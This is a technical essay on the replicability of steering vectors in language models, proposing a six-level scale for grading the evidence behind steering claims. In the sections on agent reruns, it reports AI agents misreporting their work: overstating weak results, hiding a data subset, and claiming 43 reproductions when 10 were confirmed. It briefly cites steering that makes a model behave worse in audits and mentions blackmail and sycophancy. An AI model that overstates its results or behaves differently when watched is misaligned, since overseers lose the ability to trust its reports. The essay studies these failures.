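
| Small network | Logit lens | Prediction for that layer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | The concept isn't there yet, and no method will steer it |
| High | Low | The concept is there, but a difference of means won't steer it |
| High | High | A difference of means will work |

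Billa compared $A(\ell)$ with the steering effect across the layers of four models, for three kinds of question. The 12 correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.93. Depth explains part of this correlation, since both measures rise in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for depth.

Many researchers steer at the middle layer. When Billa tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris, steering at the middle layer (13 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B, 8 of 16 in OLMo 2 1B) left the completions unchanged. Steering where the logit lens was most accurate, at layer 22 in Gemma and layer 13 in OLMo, made both models place Big Ben in Paris. The middle layer did work for refusal in Llama 3.2 1B.

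The logit lens can also miss layers where steering works. The function vectors that Nadaf tested, which set a task instead of naming an answer, worked best at layers 2 to 8. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering at layer 4 gave the right capital city 88% of the time. Without steering, the logit lens had the right answer among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. The logit lens is therefore a reasonable guide for vectors that push towards a particular next word, but other vectors need the full sweep. A trained probe can't replace the sweep either, because Billa's probes told the two groups of prompts apart more than 93% of the time at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing.

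### Extraction examples that disagree

A steering vector is an average, and an average can hide disagreement. Take the three differences from the toy example at the start, and another three with the same average:

| Differences | Average | Directional agreement |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −1), (3, 1), (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.95 |
| (2, 4), (2, −4), (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.63 |

Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between each difference $\Delta_i$ and the steering vector $v$:

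$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis posted in February 2026, Joschka Braun tested whether agreement between the differences predicts how well steering works. Across 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. Disagreement shortens the steering vector, because opposing differences cancel. On the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the vector, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 0.5 because lengths varied little within a dataset. On the least steerable datasets, it was more than four times as long, which corresponds to an agreement below 0.25.

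A replicator can also use these ratios to estimate how many pairs are needed, since 20 may be plenty for an easy behaviour but far too few for a hard one. By the formula given earlier for redrawn examples, two vectors from separate samples of 20 pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.87 at a ratio of 2, but only 0.57 at a ratio of 4. With 250 pairs, the similarities would be 0.99 and 0.94.

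Braun's other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering vector. After projecting both groups onto that line, he divided the distance between their means by their typical spread:

$$d' = \frac{|\bar x_+ - \bar x_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

If both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a cut-off halfway between them puts 2% of activations on the wrong side when $d'$ is 4, and 31% when it is 1. Steering also worked better when $d'$ was higher. This evidence comes from one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat. The 2025 paper by Braun and colleagues used the same model and datasets, so it isn't an independent test.

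In September 2026, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the idea to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_+) + \text{tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

where each trace adds up the variance of one group of activations over all dimensions. Directional agreement did almost as well, and more elaborate measures of geometry did worse.

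| Predictor | Models tested | Outcome | Correlation with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and $d'$ | 1 | Two-answer questions | Significant for both |
| Logit lens, for choosing a layer | 4 | Next word | 0.66 to 0.93 |
| Logit lens, for choosing a concept | 5 | Next word | 0.86 to 0.91 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 6 | Two-answer questions | 0.69 to 0.82 |

Only the logit lens has come close to being tested as a forecasting tool on new models. Billa set thresholds on three small models and then checked them on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. If logit lens accuracy stays below 5% at every layer, steering should have almost no effect, and if it exceeds 10% at any layer, steering will probably work. The correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 are inflated because many of the 24 concepts scored near zero on both measures. Among concepts above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84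 to 0.93 in the other three.

Pooled across all six models, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76. Predictions of steerability from this ratio would still have errors about 65% as large as the spread in steerability itself. That is accurate enough for choosing which behaviour to test first, but not for explaining why a particular effect failed to carry over.

### Poor examples or no single direction?

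Low agreement can mean that the examples are poor or that the concept has no single direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai made artificial activations with a known direction hidden among many others. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the extracted vector matched the hidden direction. So a low ratio can come from a badly recovered direction, but the experiment can't show that a direction always exists, because Bhattarai and Alhanai built one into the data.

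A replicator can tell the two explanations apart by changing the examples. If adding pairs makes the vector stable and it begins to steer, there were too few. If the vector is stable but still doesn't steer, the next step is to write pairs with fewer differences other than the behaviour. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) describes a case where this helped. GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of a small Qwen model that kept repeating itself, using a direction built from short artificial texts with and without repetition. This direction worked substantially better than one built from the model's own outputs.

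A change to the extraction prompts has to improve steering as well as agreement between the pairs. When Braun added instructions to these prompts, agreement rose so much that ten pairs were enough to produce nearly the final vector, but the vectors didn't steer clearly better. One likely reason is that every pair contained the same instructions, which would shift all the differences in the same direction whether or not that direction controls the behaviour.

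If better examples don't help at any layer, the concept may need more than one direction. In the second set of toy differences, the second number has to rise by 4 for one question and fall by 4 for another, and the average vector does neither. The replicator can group the differences by direction, build a vector for each group and test each vector on held-out questions from every group. If two vectors each work only on their own group, that is good evidence that one direction isn't enough.

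Braun's thesis attributes poor steering more to the behaviour than to the examples, because datasets that steered badly with one prompt type usually steered badly with the others. On individual questions, however, the effects often differed between prompt types, and some of the correlations were negative. This could be because each prompt type picked up a different mixture of several directions, but the evidence is only correlational.

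Sometimes an effect fails to carry over because the push has a constant strength, even though its direction is right. ZhiW shows that Astra's edit pushes along a fixed direction with a strength that depends on the current activations. If this kind of push works where a constant one fails, the concept has a usable direction, and only the constant push failed to replicate.

### An original effect that was never specific

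An effect may also disappear because the original vector had little to do with its label. Steering the original model with unrelated vectors, such as one for the position of a book on a shelf, can test this. If they change the behaviour about as much, the effect is not specific to the concept and could easily vanish or change sign in a new model. Better examples and a longer search over layers would then not help.

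If the controls have a much smaller effect than the published vector in the original model, and the other checks have found no problem, the most likely explanation is a real difference between the models. The 2-point effect should then be included with the original 30-point effect when estimating how much the effect varies between models.

### The same behaviour from a different vector

Replicators often reproduce a published behaviour with a vector that points in another direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that they should expect this. For a small push, the logits change by approximately

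$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where the Jacobian $J$ lists how much each logit changes when each activation changes slightly. The null space of $J$ contains every push $n$ for which $Jn = 0$. Adding such a push to the steering vector makes no difference to the output, since $J(v + n) = Jv$.

Suppose a model has three activations and two logits, one for the positive answer and one for the negative:

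$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad n = \begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ -2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The vector $v$ raises the positive logit by 2 and leaves the negative one unchanged. Since $Jn = 0$, the vector $v + n = (0, -2, 2)$ has the same effect, although it is perpendicular to $v$. But the Jacobian differs between prompts. If its top row is (1, 0, 0) on the next prompt, $v$ still raises the positive logit by 2, while $v + n$ has no effect.

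The paper's experiments are less convincing than its algebra. A real Jacobian has many more rows than columns, so it may have no null space. The paper infers a large null space because activations vary in few directions, but later layers may still respond to a push in a direction that rarely varies. The main test adds a perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector. If the steering vector has length 10, the sum has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with it, so we would expect similar behaviour anyway.

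An appendix tests perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector itself. For formality in Qwen2.5 3B, steering moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector moved them by another 40.9, so steering with and without the added vector was far from equivalent. The paper cites as reassurance a larger shift of 57.8 when a random vector replaces the steering vector. But that replacement also removes the steering vector's effect. Two unrelated shifts of 43.7 and 40.9 would combine to $\sqrt{43.7^2 + 40.9^2}$, or 59.9, close to the observed 57.8, so the comparison doesn't show that perpendicular vectors are especially harmless.

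The conclusion still holds for most replications, for the simpler reason that they compare only one number, such as the average change in a logit difference. When steering is weak, this change is $\alpha\,\bar g \cdot v$, where $\bar g$ is the average gradient over the prompts. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, matching that number fixes one component of $v$ and leaves the other 4,095 free. Matching the effects on 500 separate questions is a much stricter test because it imposes up to 500 constraints.

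A replication that gets the same behaviour from a different vector therefore supports the claim that the method works, but it doesn't show that either vector is how the model represents honesty. The paper calls this limitation "representational, not functional". Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reports that steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B almost never broke down into the matching autoencoder features, with a recovery rate of at most 0.4%. Autoencoders miss features and some of their labels are wrong, so this result can't prove that the vectors lack the concepts they are named after, but it gives some reason to doubt that they represent them.

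The replicator should compare the two vectors on new kinds of prompts and on their side effects, where they are most likely to differ. Cosine similarity between the vectors is a poor substitute for these tests. In Nadaf's study, the task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation in how well vectors carried over between templates, and adding cosine similarity explained at most about one percentage point more.

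### Different behaviour from the same vector

In November 2026, Hewitt trained one vector to steer for four tasks, including negative sentiment, with each strength of the vector steering for only one task. He also trained two vectors that each steer for their own task but whose sum steers for an unrelated third. These results contradict the common assumptions about linear directions that a longer vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts.

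If the small-push approximation held, changing $\alpha$ would only rescale $\alpha J v$, and neither result could occur. So Hewitt's vectors must depend on the nonlinear response of later layers, which matters more as the push grows.

A replicator who adds the published vector to the original model and sees a different behaviour should check the strength before doubting the result, because the vector may have been rescaled or added at more tokens. If the published behaviour returns at the original strength, the effect has replicated, but the claim holds only for a range of strengths. If it does not return at any strength, the prompts or the code probably differ. A sweep that records only the target score would miss a shift to a different behaviour, so the replicator should also read the outputs at each strength. If a method combines several vectors, the replicator should test the combination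 separately.

Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so his result shows that they exist, but not that an ordinary difference of means is likely to be one. He anticipates the objection that trained vectors are unnatural, and replies that averages of activations are odd too and that trained vectors steer better. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a difference of means must reveal the model's own concepts, but it doesn't establish how common the problem is. A replicator can use a strength sweep to determine whether a particular vector has it.

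### The case for linear directions

Hewitt accepts that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. He objects to relying on linearity everywhere. People who steer models for practical reasons can agree with him and still use directions, because they need a vector that changes the behaviour, even if other vectors would change it too. Astra's edit is a recent example of a useful fixed direction.

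New evidence also suggests that models share a good deal of linear structure. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's activations at "France", rotated and rescaled them, and put them in place of another model's activations at "Germany". The second model then output "Paris" when prompted for the capital of Germany. Across 12 models from eight families, such swaps succeeded in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when the replacement activations came from the same model. Maps more flexible than rotation and rescaling rarely did better.

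Cheng and colleagues moved whole activations for facts, not steering vectors for behaviours, so their result doesn't show that honesty or refusal has a single direction. But it does suggest that, when a replication fails, the replicator could also rotate the published vector into the new model and compare it with the vector extracted there. If the rotated vector works and the extracted one doesn't, the extraction examples are probably at fault. If both fail, the result is much less informative, because the rotation may not have preserved the vector.

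## Grading the evidence for a steering claim

A claim that a steering vector works may rest on three hand-picked completions or on tests in eight models. Grading the evidence would let readers quickly tell such claims apart. The scale below is a proposal that no conference or journal uses, and its numbers could reasonably be set higher or lower.

### Six levels

| Level | Minimum design | What to report | Claim it supports |
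|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chosen prompts | Steered and unsteered answers to the same prompts | How many prompts, vectors and samples the team tried, and how it picked those shown | The effect can occur in this model |
| 2. Rerun | Someone outside the team runs the released code and gets the published figure | Code, data, model version, chat template, layer, strength, token positions | The published figure follows from the published method |
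| 3. Held-out prompts and controls | 500 random prompts that played no part in building or tuning the vector, and 19 control directions, some from unrelated contrasts | A histogram of effects by prompt, the anti-steerable share, the effect of every control, the share of coherent outputs | This vector changes this outcome in this model, on prompts of this kind |
| 4. Seeds | Ten vectors from ten draws of examples, each with a new training seed if the vector is trained. Feature steering also needs five new autoencoders. | The effect of every vector, including failures | The recipe works in this model, not just one lucky vector |
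| 5. Unrelated models | One model from each of eight developers, with the same search budget in each | The effect in each model, the standard deviation between models, a prediction interval | The recipe works in models like these, within this range |
| 6. Independent replication | Another team registers a plan, then tests new prompts and some new models | The plan, every change to it, and the result whatever it is | The claim held up when people with no stake in it tested it |

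Grades apply to individual claims because one paper can contain a narrow claim with good evidence and a broad one with very little. To hold a level, a claim must also have passed the levels below it, except that nobody needs to rerun the old code if another team gets the effect on new data. A failure counts at whatever level it happens.

Five developers would be enough for a rough estimate at level 5, but eight would give a much better one. If the effect appears in every model tested, going from five to eight lowers the upper limit on the share of such models that lack it from 45% to 31%. The t value in the prediction interval also falls, from 3.18 to 2.45.

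Seeds come before models here because a team with one vector per model can't tell whether a difference between models is real or comes from a lucky draw of examples. The reverse order would also be reasonable, since a second model will often be more informative than a second draw. Ten draws of examples gave very similar refusal vectors, whereas function vectors worked well in some models and hardly at all in others.

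A high level doesn't mean the effect is large or useful. A vector could reach level 6 and still have a smaller effect than adding a sentence to the prompt.

### One deployed model

A claim about one production model can skip level 5, but it then needs stricter controls because there are no results from other models to show whether the effect is peculiar to that one. The test should include at least 59 control directions, and all of them should have a weaker effect than the intended vector, so that at most about 5% of unrelated directions could match it. The test should also include a plain prompt that asks for the same behaviour and use a random sample of real user prompts.

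If the developer will only use one fixed vector, level 4 is also unnecessary, because resampling the examples would produce vectors that nobody plans to use.

### What conferences ask for

Conference checklists are the closest existing thing to such a scale. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, along with a code-sharing policy and a challenge to reproduce accepted papers. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under half to about three quarters in a year. But authors marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, and only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful. Reviewers confirmed the code for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said they had provided it. Pineau and colleagues had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

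Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 checklist responses from NLP conferences. Authors reported more about their settings and summary statistics after the conferences introduced the checklist. They claimed to release code for only 46% of submissions. Reviewers, who seldom run the code, rated those submissions 8% higher for reproducibility, the largest difference for any checklist item.

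Some of the questions conferences ask about experiments suit steering well. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* covers the number of runs, the bounds of each setting searched and the rule for choosing the best one. For steering, the bounds and selection rule would apply to the search over layers and strengths. In 2024, the machine learning conference ICML asked for error bars over random seeds.

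A "no" has different consequences on the conference checklists and on the proposed six-level scale. ICML accepts "no because the code is proprietary". The NeurIPS form, in a copy titled *paper information checklist*, accepts a "no" on error bars if they would have required too much computing. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. That is sensible for a conference, which wants honest answers, but a completed checklist therefore shows what the authors disclosed and very little about how far their claim holds. On the proposed scale, a "no" is equally acceptable, but it narrows the claim.

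Conferences have also become more open to replications. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers makes the checklist compulsory and lists "Negative Results" as a type of contribution, though it holds them to a high standard. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes the long-running reproducibility challenge an official NeurIPS track in 2026, open to both successful and failed replications. But the track covers only replications of papers published since 2025, so a replication of the founding steering results from 2023 would not qualify.

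### Agents that rerun interpretability research

A checklist relies on authors to describe their own work. In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues had AI agents run the code instead. Their system, MechEvalAgent, is built on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. They tried it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. Other agents had produced 20 of these, ten to repeat known results and ten to answer open questions. People wrote the other ten, including the original work on function vectors.

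The system applies yes-or-no checks in three groups. For coherence, it compares the plan, the code, the results and the conclusions. For reproducibility, it runs the code, and then an agent that has not seen the report repeats the experiment from the plan and the code. Another agent checks whether the new numbers are within 5% of the original ones. For generalizability, an agent gets up to three attempts to find a new model or a new input on which the finding holds. Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and counted a check as failed if it failed in any run.

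More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The first figure makes the projects look worse than they are. If a flawless project faced eleven checks and each run wrongly failed it on a check 5% of the time, it would fail at least one check 43% of the time in a single run, and 82% of the time across three runs if their mistakes were independent. The three runs mostly agreed, so their mistakes were not independent, but counting a project as failed after any single failed check is still harsh. Some checks also have little to do with whether a result is true. One fails a project for redundant code, and on that check the system agreed with human experts only 30% to 40% of the time.

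The coherence failures are more worrying. In 80% of the projects (all 20 written by agents and four of the ten written by humans), the key results lacked error bars or any other measure of uncertainty. In 23% of projects, important choices or conclusions lacked a justification. One agent wrote that its results "strongly" supported a circuit, a small set of components meant to reproduce a behaviour, even though the circuit achieved −4.2% of the full model's performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without saying that it had used only the first 20 examples, and the correlation on the full data was 0.72. One human project lacked the code for two of its published analyses, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

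Three of the paper's authors also judged the projects using the same list, with one person judging each project. They agreed with the system on more than 80% of checks. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the system could not run the code or could read only the report. The system found 67 of the 87 problems that the human judges found, and 51 that they missed. The 20 it missed included a figure that an agent had presented as an average over several tasks when it came from only one.

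Passing all these checks would establish little beyond level 2 for a steering claim. The generalizability checks are especially lenient, because one success in three attempts is enough. If each attempt used a different model, an effect that exists in only half of all models would pass 88% of the time.

### What cheap reruns change

The human judges needed 3.35 hours for each human-written project, and the system needed about one hour. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents try to reproduce one central result from each of 100 NeurIPS papers, at an average cost of $12.21 per run and $66 per confirmed reproduction. The best success rate was 41% on papers with code, data and trained weights, 27% where the agent had to train the model, and 15% where it had to write the code. The study left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so the strongest agents would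 probably do better. Steering papers with released code should also be among the easier cases, because the models are usually public and need no training.

At these prices, any steering result with public code should be taken past level 1. A replicator could also ask the agent to add 19 control directions to each rerun. The original papers often lack these controls, and adding them would provide much of the evidence for level 3 at little extra cost.

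However, a failed rerun is weak evidence against a paper. Suppose 80% of papers are sound, and an agent reproduces half of the sound ones and none of the others. After one failure, the chance that the paper is unsound rises only from 20% to 33%. Salunkhe and colleagues found that in 76 of their 400 trials, the agent followed the method faithfully but still missed the published figure. They could not tell whether the agent, the seed or the hardware was responsible. Agents' reports of success need checking too. One agent claimed 43 reproductions, but the separate model that graded the runs confirmed only 10.

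Success also depends on the field. In *PaperDoctor* (2026), 132 of 167 reproduction plans for prominent ICML papers ran, but only 19 gave the published number. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale* (2026), an agent came within 5% of the published value for 76% of 571 claims in computational physics. Physicists often calculate well-defined quantities with standard software. Steering papers leave more settings unstated, and asking the authors about these may help more than using a better agent. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 255 papers, where 85% of results held when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply, though authors with sound results may have been more willing to help.

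In the largest reproduction effort so far, 1,221 people used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. In *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, Abid reports at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Different teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, and some supposed refutations turned out to be wrong. The agents did find subtle errors, so they can do more than repeat a paper's mistakes. One was an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long, which is similar to the scoring error in DoLa.

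Agents are less reliable at deciding what a result means. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which agents reviewing student projects caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. Many hard questions about steering are of this kind. An agent could reproduce a rise in blackmail without checking whether an unrelated vector, such as one about a bookshelf, would do the same, or whether a multiple-choice score is a fair measure of sycophancy. The rules of a rerun can also change the claim being tested. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for those agents, lets them replace a closed model with a similar open one when the model is not the paper's contribution. For most steering claims, that would test the effect in another model rather than rerun the original experiment.

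### Four published claims, graded

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The Golden Gate Bridge feature makes Claude 3 Sonnet bring up the bridge | Level 1 | The public saw it work for a day, but Anthropic published no count of failures and outsiders can't rerun it |
| Subtracting the Testing vs. Conversation vector makes Claude Opus 4.6 behave worse in audits | Level 1 | Unrelated vectors did much less, but there were far fewer than 59 of them and outsiders can't rerun it |
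| A vector from contrasting answers makes Llama 2 Chat more corrigible | Level 2 | Tan and colleagues confirmed it on held-out questions, but a comparison with 19 control directions is missing |
| Function vectors can replace worked examples in language models generally | Failed at level 5 | In tests on up to 36 models, 24% of model-task pairs stayed below half the accuracy that examples give, even after a large search |

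The bridge claim is almost certainly true despite its low grade, which reflects how little of it outsiders can check. The Opus claim has the same grade, although Anthropic designed that experiment much more carefully. This is a weakness of the scale, which gives no credit for partly meeting a level, so the reason given beside each grade matters as much as the grade itself.

The corrigibility claim could probably reach level 3 within a day, since the model, questions and code are public. The general claim about function vectors failed, but this does not rule out narrower claims, such as that they work for particular tasks in GPT-J. No published steering result seems to have reached level 6.

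### The runs for one study at level 5

Suppose a team wants to raise a claim to level 5 using eight models of about 8 billion parameters each. In each model, the team tries 24 combinations of layer and strength on 50 pilot questions, for the main vector and for each of the 19 controls. The other nine vectors reuse the main vector's setting.

| Step in each model | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
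| Search for layer and strength | 20 directions × 24 settings × 50 questions | 24,000 |
| Unsteered answers | 500 questions | 500 |
| Vectors from ten draws of examples | 10 × 500 | 5,000 |
| Control directions | 19 × 500 | 9,500 |
| Main vector at half strength and reversed | 2 × 500 | 1,000 |
| Total | | 40,000 |

Eight models need 320,000 runs, or 64 million tokens if each answer has 200 tokens. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor, generating them takes about 18 hours and costs $36 at the $2 per hour that Salunkhe and colleagues use. A judge model that reads 500 tokens per answer, at an assumed $1 per million tokens, adds $160. The study costs about $200 in computing. Setting up eight chat templates, checking the code and reading the outputs could easily take someone three weeks.

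With the standard deviations from the earlier budget example (including 15 points between models), the average effect would have a standard error of 5.5 points, and the prediction interval for a new model would be ±39 points. If the average effect were 30 points, that interval would run from −9 to 69 points, which includes zero. The team would still have met level 5, but it would have to report that interval with its claim.

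Feature steering takes much more compute, because five new autoencoders for each of eight models makes 40 to train, each on perhaps 500 million tokens.

### Small groups, closed models and judgement

Small groups can afford the computing this scale requires for ordinary vectors, and they can reduce it. A group that has already tested 500 questions in its first model can use 100 in each model at level 5, because differences between models cause most of the error. It can also copy the original relative depth and relative strength instead of searching, though its claim then covers only that setting. With both changes, the study needs 25,600 runs, and the standard error rises only from 5.5 to 5.6 points. Labour is a greater burden than computing, but several groups could share it by taking one or two models each, as the psychologists in Many Labs did with their samples. A group can also stop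 at level 3 and claim only what that level supports.

Claims about closed models are harder to grade on this scale. A claim about Claude, for example, stays at level 1 unless Anthropic gives outsiders access. A developer could give a body such as AISI temporary access to run the code, or let it choose the test prompts and control directions after the developer has fixed the vector. Until then, the developer can at least report everything required for level 3. Relaxing the standard because access is difficult would be a mistake, since developers may base release decisions on these claims.

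The strongest objection is that a checklist replaces judgement. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, complains of "statistics creep" in the NeurIPS questions. He accepts the value of checking whether a randomised method gives stable results, but not that authors needed a longer list of rules. One addition he criticises is a question about which sources of variability the error bars capture. For steering, that may be the most useful question on the form, because error bars from five output seeds look the same on a graph as error bars from ten extraction draws but support different claims.

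Recht's general worry is still justified. A team could meet level 3 with 19 random directions and one weak, unrelated contrast, or meet level 5 with eight models it already knew would respond. It could also pass every level while measuring the wrong outcome, such as multiple-choice scores for a refusal vector that hardly changes free text. A reviewer has to judge the outcome and the controls before the level, and should name the outcome and model in the grade, as in "level 3 for multiple-choice answers in Llama 2 13B Chat", so that readers don't mistake it for a grade on refusal in conversation.
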